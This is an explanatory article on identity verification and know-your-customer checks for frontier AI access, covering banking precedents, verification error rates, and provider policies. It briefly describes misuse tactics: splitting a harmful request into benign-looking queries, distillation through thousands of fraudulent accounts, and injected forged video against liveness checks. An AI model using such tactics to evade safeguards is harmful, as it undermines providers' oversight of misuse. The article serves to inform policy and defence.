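# Identity verification and know-your-customer requirements for access to frontier AI models

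## What does "know your customer" mean for an AI model?

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, judging the risk they pose, and monitoring what they do afterward. It comes from banking, where it is meant to keep criminals and terrorists from moving money through ordinary accounts. Since 2025, AI companies have begun to apply parts of it to frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. Some developers, organizations and ordinary users must now show a government-issued ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, to use certain models or features. Lawmakers and researchers have discussed making such checks compulsory.

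Identity verification is the part of KYC that checks that a claimed identity is real and belongs to the person presenting it. Authentication, by a password or code at each login, shows only that the same account holder has come back. Age checks only have to establish whether someone is old enough for a service, not who they are.

### How banks do it

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, is the US Treasury bureau that works against money laundering, and its rules for banks give a fair picture of the full practice. It has four steps: identify the customer, verify the identity, rate the risk, and monitor what the customer does later. (The official list, in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, runs the first two together and adds a separate duty about the owners of companies.)

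To identify a customer, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identification number. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain that staff can verify the identity by looking at an unexpired government ID with a photograph, comparing the details with other sources, or checking references with another bank. The bank must have a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to be certain. To rate the risk, the bank works out what the account is for and how the customer might abuse it. It then monitors the account for as long as it is open, looking for unexpected transactions, reporting suspicious ones, and updating its records. KYC goes beyond the document check at the start because a money launderer may hold a genuine passport, and then only the risk rating and monitoring can catch them.

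*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, outlines know-your-customer checks for models with dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate research and attacks. A developer could ask for a government ID, search terrorist lists and news reports, and read the applicant's past queries for signs of trouble. After granting access, it could watch for connections from sanctioned countries, usage far above the expected volume, and changes in account ownership. The paper also describes how bank customers split money over several days or accounts to avoid a US requirement to report transactions above $10,000 in one day, until lawmakers made such splitting a crime. Model users can similarly break a harmful request into many queries that each look benign.

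The analogy with banking is limited because a payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, while a request to a model is free text or code, and a program may have generated it along with thousands more. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, compares KYC for model use with KYC for the rental of large computing clusters. Cluster rental involves big, identifiable customers and long jobs, whereas model use involves a high volume of small, often machine-generated requests, and monitoring them intrudes further on users' privacy.

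### When the customer is a company

For organizations, the practice is called know your business (KYB). The provider has to verify that the organization exists, identify who owns it, and confirm that the person filling in the form is authorized to act for it.

Ownership is the hard part, because companies can own other companies. The aim is to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the organization. Under the US bank rule, that means everyone who holds at least 25 percent of the equity, directly or indirectly, plus one person who runs the business, such as the chief executive. In an example from FinCEN, two firms, A and B, own the customer. Allan holds 30 percent of the customer through A, so he counts as a beneficial owner. Betty also counts, because her 20 percent through A and 16⅔ percent through B add up to 36⅔ percent. Carl and Diane don't count, because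 each holds only 16⅔ percent, through B.

The rule relies heavily on trust. A company may not put forward a nominee or "straw man" as its owner, but the bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure itself. It may rely on what the company's representative reports unless it knows of something that casts doubt on the report. In February 2026 FinCEN loosened the duty further. Instead of checking owners every time a company opens an account, banks may now check them when it opens its first account, and again only when doubts arise or the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

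Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies an ownership test similar to a bank's, but it looks for where a customer's parent companies are headquartered rather than which people ultimately own the customer. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organizations under the control of jurisdictions where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, wherever the organizations themselves operate. To reach subsidiaries incorporated abroad, the ban includes any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. How Anthropic identifies these owners is less clear. *Identity verification on Claude* tells organizations to have ready a legal name, an address, a registration number and the applicant's own ID. It does not ask for information about owners, though Anthropic could look that up elsewhere.

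### Who is in a position to ask

Unlike a bank's customers, people who use an AI model may never deal with the company that made it, so what "know your customer" means depends largely on how they access the model.

| Route to the model | Who deals with the user | Where an identity check could come |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The model's developer | At sign-up, or when the user reaches a restricted feature |
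| Model API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) | The model's developer | At the first API key, or before access to a particular model |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | At the opening of the cloud account, or on a separate form for certain models |
| Third-party product built on the API | The product's maker | At the product's own sign-up |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody, after the download | At the download page, if anywhere |
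| Own training on rented chips | The compute provider, which rents out the chips | At the opening of the account, or when the rental passes a certain size |

A developer can ask users of its own app and API directly for proof of identity. OpenAI sometimes asks users for a copy of a government ID, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, and it also requires a phone check for an account's first API key. An API may also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. The developer can ask for proof of identity at that point too, and has reason to, because fine-tuning on harmful data can weaken a model's safeguards.

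When people use a model through another company, the developer may know that company but not the person typing. Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint from Microsoft, proposed that for sensitive uses, whichever company has the direct relationship with the customer should know who they are, whether that company is the model developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. He left open who should collect and keep which data. Some intermediaries, such as resellers that may be passing off one model as another, are also unlikely to check IDs carefully. *KBF* (2026), a study of how to identify the model behind a relay or reseller, audited 28 such "shadow API" endpoints and found 7 whose answers did not match the advertised model.

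Open-weight models remove the relationship between provider and customer, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A website could ask for a name at download, but people can pass copies on, and no provider sees what they do with them. Stolen weights raise the same problem. Someone who trains a model on rented chips still deals with a company that could ask for identification, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed legally requiring such companies to identify their customers.

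### What the checks are for

Anthropic says it verifies users to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law, reasons broad enough to cover almost anything. The gravest specific concerns are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Egan and Heim warned that frontier models could carry out sophisticated automated attacks and help non-experts design new bioweapons. Fraud is a more ordinary concern and probably more common. In 2020, OpenAI was already cutting off customers for spam, intentional deception and fake grassroots campaigns.

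Providers also worry about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out in a busy software firm's traffic. The same campaigns broke Anthropic's regional restrictions, so preventing distillation overlaps with keeping out users from barred countries. Providers also want bans to last. A banned user can open a new account with a new email address in minutes, but a check that ties the account to a person makes that harder. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* accordingly limits each individual to verifying one account or organization.

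An identity check can counter these harms by deterring would-be misusers, denying them access, or helping to identify them afterward. Discussions of KYC often don't distinguish between the three.

Requiring people to give their real names can deter them from misusing a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that verified identities and auditable records deter misuse of rented computing power by making it traceable. The effect depends on users believing that someone will check the records and act on what they find. It is weak against people who used someone else's passport or who live where no court will reach them.

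Exclusion keeps certain people out before they have done anything. Besides a name, the provider needs a rule for whom to refuse, which might be based on a sanctions list, the person's country, an earlier ban, or the lack of a legitimate reason for wanting the capability. A first-time attacker with a valid driver's license passes a check of identity alone.

Attribution means finding out afterwards who was responsible. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research firm Forrester, suggests that one reason for OpenAI's check on organizations may have been the need to connect true identities to prompts and responses that slip past the model's safeguards. Attribution does not always require an ID. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic traced each of the distillation campaigns to a particular AI developer through request metadata, matching IP addresses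 and signs in the infrastructure, even though the accounts were fraudulent. It is unclear whether such clues would identify a single careful individual.

The aim of an identity check also determines what a provider has to keep. To exclude people, the provider could in principle check a document once, record whether the person passed, and delete the rest, although it would have to keep some identifying information to recognize a banned person who returns. To attribute activity to a named person, it must keep a record linking the name to the account's activity for as long as someone might need it.

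### Screening before the ID checks

AI providers screened their customers for years before they asked for identity documents. OpenAI announced its API on June 11, 2020, and offered access to its language model GPT-3 through a private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The company had worried about malicious use of the earlier GPT-2, and it argued in its announcement that an API was the safer way to release a model because the company could adjust access if harmful applications appeared. It admitted only approved customers and use cases. Every application then had to pass a review before it went live, in which OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. According to *Going live*, a chapter from a Packt guide for developers, an application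 counted as live if it served more than five people, including colleagues, and a developer who skipped the review could lose their API key without warning.

By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day (VentureBeat, *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*). That November, OpenAI let any developer in a supported country sign up. It could still review applications before launch and monitor for misuse (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

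Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, restricted access for longer. As late as July 2024, it offered the service only to approved enterprise customers and partners, according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's *Exploring Azure OpenAI Service access options* lists what applicants had to provide, including their Azure subscription ID, company information, contact details and the models they wanted. They also had to attest to every use they intended. Microsoft vetted them and could refuse at its discretion. By June 2026, it required the form only for specially designated models and from customers who wanted to change the safety filters or the abuse monitoring. The published descriptions suggest that both companies mainly wanted to know what an applicant meant to build, and neither description mentions a personal ID.

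*Governing AI* introduced the banking idea in May 2023. In it, Smith, Microsoft's president, described how banks verify identities, establish risk profiles and monitor transactions, and proposed a version for AI that he called KY3C: know your cloud, your customer and your content. Developers of designated powerful models would have to know the cloud on which those models run, and Smith wanted governments to license the data centers. Labels would identify AI-generated video and audio for the public. Only the customer part resembles what banks do, and it was the part Smith said needed more thought. Microsoft later offered to work with its customers on applying the scheme, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check*. OpenAI introduced the document check in April 2025, when it began asking for a government ID from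 the person behind an organization. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes the company's support page, which gives the purpose as "to mitigate unsafe use of AI".

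## How does an identity check work, and how often does it err?

OpenAI and Anthropic carry out their ID and selfie checks remotely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed standard for such checks, which it writes for federal agencies but companies may follow voluntarily. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into three parts: working out which person the applicant claims to be, testing whether the evidence is genuine, and confirming that it belongs to the applicant. It also grades checks by how thorough they are, using identity assurance levels from 1 to 3.

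### Checking a person

The applicant first photographs the document live, in the provider's app or on its web page, because someone could have edited an uploaded file. Software looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen or a printout instead of a card. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse scans, screenshots and mobile driver's licenses.

Next, the software tests whether the document is genuine. It checks the format, looks for tampering and for security features such as holograms, and compares the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable strip. These tests can't show that a government issued the document, so the checker also has to compare the name, date of birth and ID number with the issuer's records, such as those of a state motor vehicle department, or with another reliable database. The NIST standard requires this comparison, but a company that accepts IDs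 from most countries, as Anthropic does, probably can't make it for all of them.

The software then compares the portrait on the document with the selfie. It converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar the lists are, as Grother, a NIST researcher, explains in *Face Recognition* (2026). If the score is above a threshold set by whoever runs the system, the software treats the faces as the same person's. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine applicants.

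A liveness check tests whether the selfie comes from a living person at the camera rather than a photo, a recording or a generated image. Active checks require the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyze the picture. Attackers may also bypass the camera and insert forged video into the data sent to the provider. Temoshok and colleagues require defenses against this but warn that these defenses don't stop every attack.

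An applicant who presents their own genuine document may still be someone the provider has to refuse, so the provider screens applicants against sanctions lists and fraud records. The NIST standard requires a search of death records, which can expose someone using a dead person's identity. It also recommends checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long the phone or email account has existed, and whether the applicant's device was involved in earlier fraud.

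The provider then accepts the applicant, refuses them, or asks for another try. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that trained staff help people who can't get through the automated process, for example because they have just changed their name. OpenAI does not let staff override its results manually, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Someone also has to store the result and perhaps the images. For Anthropic, the vendor Persona holds the ID and the selfie.

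The tests catch different frauds. A forged card with the applicant's own portrait will pass the face match, so only the document test or the issuer's records can expose it. A stolen card is genuine, so the face match and the liveness check are the main ways to stop the thief. Only the screening might stop someone who shows their own valid ID.

### Checking a company

To verify a company, the provider starts with its legal name and registration number. It looks the company up in an official business register to confirm that it exists and that the address matches, and compares the tax number with tax records. It then asks who owns the company, traces ownership to the beneficial owners, and screens them too. Finally, it requires proof that the applicant may act for the company, such as a listing as a director or a signed authorization, and checks that person's own ID.

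OpenAI's business check may involve registration and tax records, official documents, risk screening, and evidence that the applicant has the authority to complete the check. OpenAI does not list owners among the information that applicants should prepare.

A register entry proves little about what a company does. A real startup with one employee and a firm that exists to hide the real customer can look the same in the register. The NIST standard covers only natural persons, so it sets no error limits for company checks.

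### How often the tests fail

A check can wrongly accept a fraudulent applicant (false acceptance) or wrongly reject a genuine one (false rejection). The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry specification, defines the false acceptance rate as the share of fraudulent documents that a system confirms as genuine, and the false rejection rate as the share of genuine documents that it denies. A false acceptance rate of 10% means that the system accepts one fake in ten, not that one accepted document in ten is fake. When a system compares two faces, engineers call the errors in a single comparison false matches and false non-matches.

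The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems in 2025 at a facility in Maryland. It set its own threshold for passing, and a stricter goal, for each kind of error.

| Test | NIST limit on wrong acceptances | NIST limit on wrong rejections | Systems that met the DHS thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 10% of fakes | 10% of genuine documents | 1 of 7 met both |
| Liveness | Under 7% of spoofs | Not specified | 4 of 18 for stopping spoofs, 10 of 18 for accepting real people |
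| Face match | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 of 16 met all |

The document check was the weakest step. DHS tested the systems with ID cards from Maryland and California and fakes from one of its own investigative laboratories, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Microblink, a vendor, reports that it alone met every threshold, accepting 0.88% of fakes and rejecting 3.15% of genuine cards. DHS withheld the vendors' names, so buyers can identify a system's results only if its vendor discloses them, and vendors that did badly have little reason to do so.

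Liveness checks did somewhat better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for stopping spoofs. That system, which Paravision has identified as its own, let through 1.7% of spoofs, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people, and took 2.3 seconds. An active system stopped every spoof but rejected about 6% of real people, slightly more than the 5% that DHS allowed.

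DHS tested face matching on 16 systems, using 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Face matching was the most reliable test overall, although three systems failed to recognize genuine applicants more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times its usual level when impostors were demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven systems kept the rate acceptable. Shufti, one of the better vendors, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. A low error rate against random strangers can therefore overstate the protection against a person who borrows a sibling's ID.

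An applicant has to pass all of these tests, so each test adds to the chance of a wrongful rejection. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces, the most that NIST allows, and 5% of living people, the most that DHS allows. If the errors are independent, the system rejects 1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95), or about 15%, of honest applicants on the first try.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) found rates close to that. The researchers worked with the US General Services Administration, which recruited 3,991 people to try five complete commercial systems on their own phones between August 2023 and April 2024. Four of the systems rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. The systems may have improved since, and providers that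 allow several attempts will refuse fewer people. But the results leave out participants who gave up partway, some for technical reasons. The study did not measure how many impostors the systems would have accepted.

### Differences by skin tone, sex and age

One of the five systems rejected 15.8% of participants on average, but rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. The system with the lowest error rate showed no significant difference by race, skin tone, age or sex, but its margin of error was 4.5 percentage points, so Fatima and colleagues could have missed smaller gaps.

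Poor photography explains many false rejections. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives examples such as too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, and a camera at the wrong angle for someone very tall or short. Error rates also varied significantly between smartphones in an earlier round of DHS tests, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Paravision writes that DHS found higher error rates among older users for some active liveness checks. Grother lists children, injuries and long gaps between photos among the other causes of failed face matches.

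False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are good. An algorithm that has learned from too few faces of one group may give two strangers from that group too high a similarity score. Grother reports higher false match rates for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the old and the very young, with large variations between algorithms. He gives results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to produce about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. For two men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. A high false match rate makes members of a group easier to impersonate, but it doesn't keep them out.

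Temoshok and colleagues require that a face-matching system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. For example, if it fails to recognize 0.6% of genuine users overall, it may fail to recognize no more than 0.75% of those in any one group.

### Why most rejected applicants are honest

If few applicants are malicious, most of the people rejected by even an accurate check will be honest. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 applicants, 0.1% are malicious, and the check rejects 90% of them along with 2% of the honest applicants. It therefore rejects 900 malicious applicants and 19,980 honest ones.

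| | Applicants | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,880 | 979,120 |

About 4% of those rejected are malicious, or one for every 22 honest people, so a failed check is weak evidence that someone is malicious. The check still reduces the malicious share from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,800 admitted users. But 100 malicious people get in, and one may be enough to cause some kinds of harm.

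The invented error rates are also optimistic. With a false rejection rate of 10.5%, the best that Fatima and colleagues measured, the check would turn away almost 105,000 honest people, and fewer than 1% of those rejected would be malicious. The 90% catch rate is optimistic too, because some malicious applicants will use their own valid IDs. If half do and appear on no list, a check that stops 90% of the others would catch 450 and admit 550.

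False matches become more likely when a provider wants to recognize a banned person who returns with a different document, because it has to compare each new selfie with the face of everyone it has banned. If the false match rate is *f* and the list holds *N* faces, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. In Grother's example, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 cheats, using software that makes one false match in a million comparisons, and gets five false alarms a day. With the same software, an AI company with 50,000 banned faces (another invented number) would get a false alarm for about 5% of honest applicants.

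The company could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more of the people it had banned. Some algorithms also keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows. The NIST standard allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 searches of this kind, and it requires a person to review a match before the provider turns anyone away. That review is fallible because people are much worse than good software at comparing unfamiliar faces, though they may do better with twins and siblings.

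### The person verified and the person typing

A check establishes who was in front of the camera on one occasion. After that, the provider usually sees only a login or an API key, which is a string of characters that any person or program can use.

When the person using an account is not the person who passed the check, the reason is often innocent. Colleagues may share an account, or one employee may complete the check for a whole organization. Theft is more serious, because the attacker's abuse is recorded under an honest person's name. If the holder sells or rents out the account, the record names someone who passed the check but may know nothing about the user. Better document and face tests would not prevent this, since the holder's identity was genuine.

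A front company creates the same problem on a larger scale. Its registration is valid and its director is a real person, but someone else decides what the account is for.

The gap can be widest when a customer builds a product on the API, because the model's developer does not deal with the product's users. Most such products are ordinary software, but a service that only resells access can produce similar traffic. The developer can therefore often trace activity only as far as the customer, and investigators need the customer's records to trace it further.

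A provider can narrow the gap by asking for a new selfie at intervals, or when an account's device, location or pattern of use suddenly changes. But more checks also mean more honest users wrongly rejected. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of honest users, and the errors are independent, monthly checks would reject about 22% of them at least once a year. Selfies are also of little use for API traffic, because a program sends the requests and there may be nobody at a camera.

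## What do AI companies ask of developers and ordinary users?

Most people who use a frontier model in late 2026 never show an ID. OpenAI no longer asks for a phone number when someone opens a ChatGPT account, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*, though developers still need one for their first API key. ID checks are more likely for developers who want certain OpenAI models or features and for Claude users whose activity has caught Anthropic's attention. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI mostly ask only for a payment method and sometimes a form.

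### OpenAI's organization check

Organizations that passed OpenAI's April 2025 document check received a status called Verified Organization. The ID had to come from a country where OpenAI offers its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, as Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*.

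Litan, an analyst interviewed by IT Brew, called OpenAI's check simpler than Microsoft's system but less suited to large companies, because OpenAI verified the organization and not each user. Microsoft's business customers log in through their employer's identity system. This authenticates employees, but it confirms who they are only if the employer has checked their identities.

In *O3 model fails to work and requires verification*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a reply to Denis_Pronto said that verification gave access to OpenAI's GPT Image model and to streaming for o3, then one of the company's newest reasoning models. Streaming means sending an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. Denis_Pronto found that the same unverified API key worked with o3 outside n8n, and concluded that only streaming was blocked. A complete answer can be just as harmful as a streamed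 one, but one possible reason for the restriction is that a provider can screen a complete answer before sending any of it, which is harder with streaming.

In *Image generation API not enabled on billing-enabled account*, a thread from early 2026, a developer with active billing could use OpenAI's text models but not its image model. Another user explained that the image model required organization verification.

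OpenAI said it introduced verification because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Dataconomy, which quoted the statement, suggested that OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent the theft of intellectual property, after an investigation into possible data theft by a group linked to DeepSeek. Forrester expected that OpenAI also wanted to block developers from "rogue" countries and tie each developer to a single organization. These are outsiders' guesses, but they fit the rules, since a limit on organizations per ID hampers anyone who needs many accounts, which distillation often requires.

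By November 2026 OpenAI had widened the scheme. Depending on the product, it may ask for business verification, identity verification or both, and advertisers need only the business check. The limit of one account or organization per person no longer resets after 90 days, and OpenAI may block access for people who try to verify more. A freelancer who sets up API accounts for several clients could once have verified one every 90 days, but now can't verify them all.

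OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards, but only as physical documents. It doesn't give rejected applicants further details about the decision, and its staff can't override it. Applicants who fail keep the access they already have, so a rejection should keep them from using new models and features but not break a product that already works.

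Approval for one OpenAI product may not carry over to another, and some programs, such as those for cybersecurity and biology work, have a separate review. Separately from this scheme, OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and it makes no exceptions.

### What developers report when the check fails

OpenAI's developer forum has long threads of complaints about various failures in organization verification. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, from August 2025, a customer wrote that the ID-checking vendor Persona had accepted their ID, but that OpenAI then denied them access without giving a reason or a chance to retry. A US citizen posting in *Organization could not be verified* was rejected as soon as they clicked the button, before being asked for an ID.

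Some developers were refused access even after passing verification. One company had used the image model for months when its requests began to fail, according to a post in *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*. It had to verify again, and the second attempt failed. In *Organization verified but require a verification*, from December 2025, the API rejected a developer's image requests on the grounds that the organization was not verified, although the settings page showed an "Organization Verified" notice.

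When an organization is shown as both verified and unverified, the cause is probably a software fault rather than a blurry photo or poor face match. An instant rejection might also be a fault, or OpenAI might have deliberately refused the applicant because of something it already knew about the account. OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions, so applicants can't tell which happened and don't know whether to try again, correct their details or move to a competitor.

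On November 12, 2025, OpenAI_Support replied in the thread *"Verify Organization" Issue* that the company was looking into the problem. One related thread listed below the reply has 43 replies and more than 8,500 views, and was still active in April 2026. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because people who passed in a few minutes had little reason to post, one frustrated developer can post many times, and a rate would also require the total number of applicants.

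### Anthropic's selective checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a selfie in April 2026, also through Persona. On its help page, Anthropic says a request may appear when a user tries to reach "certain capabilities," which it doesn't specify, during routine "platform integrity checks," or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A spokesperson described a narrower use, in a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

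Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses, state or provincial ID cards and national identity cards, again only as physical documents. It rejects student cards and temporary paper IDs. It is more lenient than OpenAI when a check fails, because users get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic to review the case. The first version of Anthropic's page covered only individuals and let them use a webcam. The current version adds checks on organizations and tells applicants to have a phone with a camera.

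Users can pass the check and still lose their accounts. The first version listed reasons for a ban after verification, including being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location. An ID shows the holder's age and may hint at where they live. The Information described the checks as the latest of several steps to keep out users in countries such as China. It also reported that a Beijing startup's co-founder lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly after the checks began, though he didn't know whether they were the cause.

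The checks drew much more attention when Anthropic published a new privacy policy on June 8, which took effect on July 8, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). In the passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, Anthropic says it "may ask" users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances." If they agree, it says it would collect their ID and the details on it, a photo or video of their face, a template of the face's geometry, and the verification result. Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that the policy doesn't explain what happens to users who decline.

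Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, responded to the criticism on X, writing that the update applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but not banned. Verification gave these users a way to appeal instead of losing access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026).

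As the Miami Herald noted, Anthropic's written terms are wider than that. They also cover routine checks and access to particular capabilities, where there may be nothing to appeal. Both accounts can be accurate if Anthropic uses only some of the powers its terms give it. But a post on X doesn't oblige the company to keep the checks that narrow, so the policy and the help page are a better guide to what it could ask of users.

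None of these statements includes a number. Claude has tens of millions of monthly users, so even 1% would be hundreds of thousands of people. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. Those figures don't show how many people had to produce an ID, and Shihipar was describing accounts that Anthropic had not banned. They do show that Anthropic acts against so many accounts that a small subset could still be a large number of people.

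### Claims that every Claude user must show an ID

Some reports presented "may ask" as a general requirement. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, told readers that from July 8 they might be asked for ID with every complex, multi-step task, and that they should be ready to show it "at any time." The article seems to have merged two separate changes. In Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, one item covers the data involved when Claude carries out long tasks or works with other companies' apps, and another covers age and identity checks. The summary does not require users to show ID before giving Claude a long task.

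Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic "may" ask for ID and biometric data, but its phrase "in exchange for access" makes it sound as if everyone must provide them. It also suggested that Anthropic wanted the checks so it could bring back Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The Trump administration had just ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both.

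Shihipar denied the connection, and the timing supports him, since the ID checks began in April and the order came in June. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* adds that driver's licenses in most US states don't show citizenship, so a check that accepts them could not reliably enforce a ban on foreigners. The article often calls the scheme "age verification," which is misleading. Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18, and an ID can settle a dispute about age, but the April checks were also meant to deal with fraud and abuse.

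Anthropic may also check business customers, despite reports that they are exempt. The July changes to its privacy policy apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, not to Team, Enterprise or API customers, but they do not rule out checks on businesses. Anthropic's help page now lists the details organizations should have ready.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

When Anthropic began checking users' identities, Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that the checks might prompt Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to restrict their own services further. The big cloud companies still ask little about identity for ordinary access, according to their published rules.

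Google sets usage tiers for its Gemini API largely by customers' payment history. According to a copy of its billing page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) posted in June, anyone with an active project can use certain models free, within limits. Linking a billing account raises the spending cap to $250. A customer who has paid $100 and waited three days after the first payment gets a cap of $2,000, and one who has paid $1,000 and waited 30 days gets at least $20,000. The waiting periods delay heavy use from new accounts, but Google learns little about who the customer is.

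Google asks for an ID "on rare occasions," when it sees suspicious activity in a billing account, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*. The account's administrator must then send a photo ID and an image of the payment card or a bank statement. Google may suspend the account if the documents don't arrive in time, but says that projects stay active during the check. But one developer, Prepmind_AI, reported in *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)* that every request was failing on the day a project was due to launch. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that prepaid credit doesn't work while identity verification is pending, and suggested several workarounds, including the free tier and a billing account that had already passed verification.

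Microsoft requires customers to register for some models, sometimes only briefly. In September 2025, it required registration for GPT-5 but not for the mini, nano and chat versions, and it exempted customers who already had access to o3 (Microsoft, 2025). It launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access program on September 3, 2026, and by September 14 it had opened the model to all customers of Foundry, its AI platform, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Microsoft has stricter requirements for turning off the safety filters, and considers requests only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program.

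Amazon made nearly all the models on Bedrock, its AI platform, available by default in October 2025. The exception was Anthropic's models, which required a one-time form, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Customers enter a company name, a website, an industry, the intended users and a description of the use, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. A student without a company can give a GitHub profile instead. Amazon grants access immediately after a successful submission, so probably no one reads the answers first. Some customers fail at this step, including one who reported in *Anthropic FTU form blocked* that Amazon rejected the form as unauthorized even though the account had a valid card and no unpaid bills.

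xAI, which makes the Grok models, uses one account for both its chatbot and its API, according to xAI. Poryvay (2026), in *How to Get Your Grok (XAI) API Key*, a guide from the software company Apideck, describes signing up with an email address, receiving $25 in credit and paying for use after that. The guide does not mention an ID.

The table lists the general requirements in late 2026, but not those of the special programs for cybersecurity and biology. The xAI entry reflects the sign-up process in May.

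| Provider | Who faces a check | When | Proof | What they lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, verification | Some developers, organizations and advertisers | Before certain models, features or products | Physical government ID and sometimes a selfie; business records; or both | The new model, feature or product, but not existing access |
| OpenAI, other checks | New API developers; occasionally any user | At the first API key; when OpenAI questions eligibility | Phone number; government ID | The API key; possibly use of the service |
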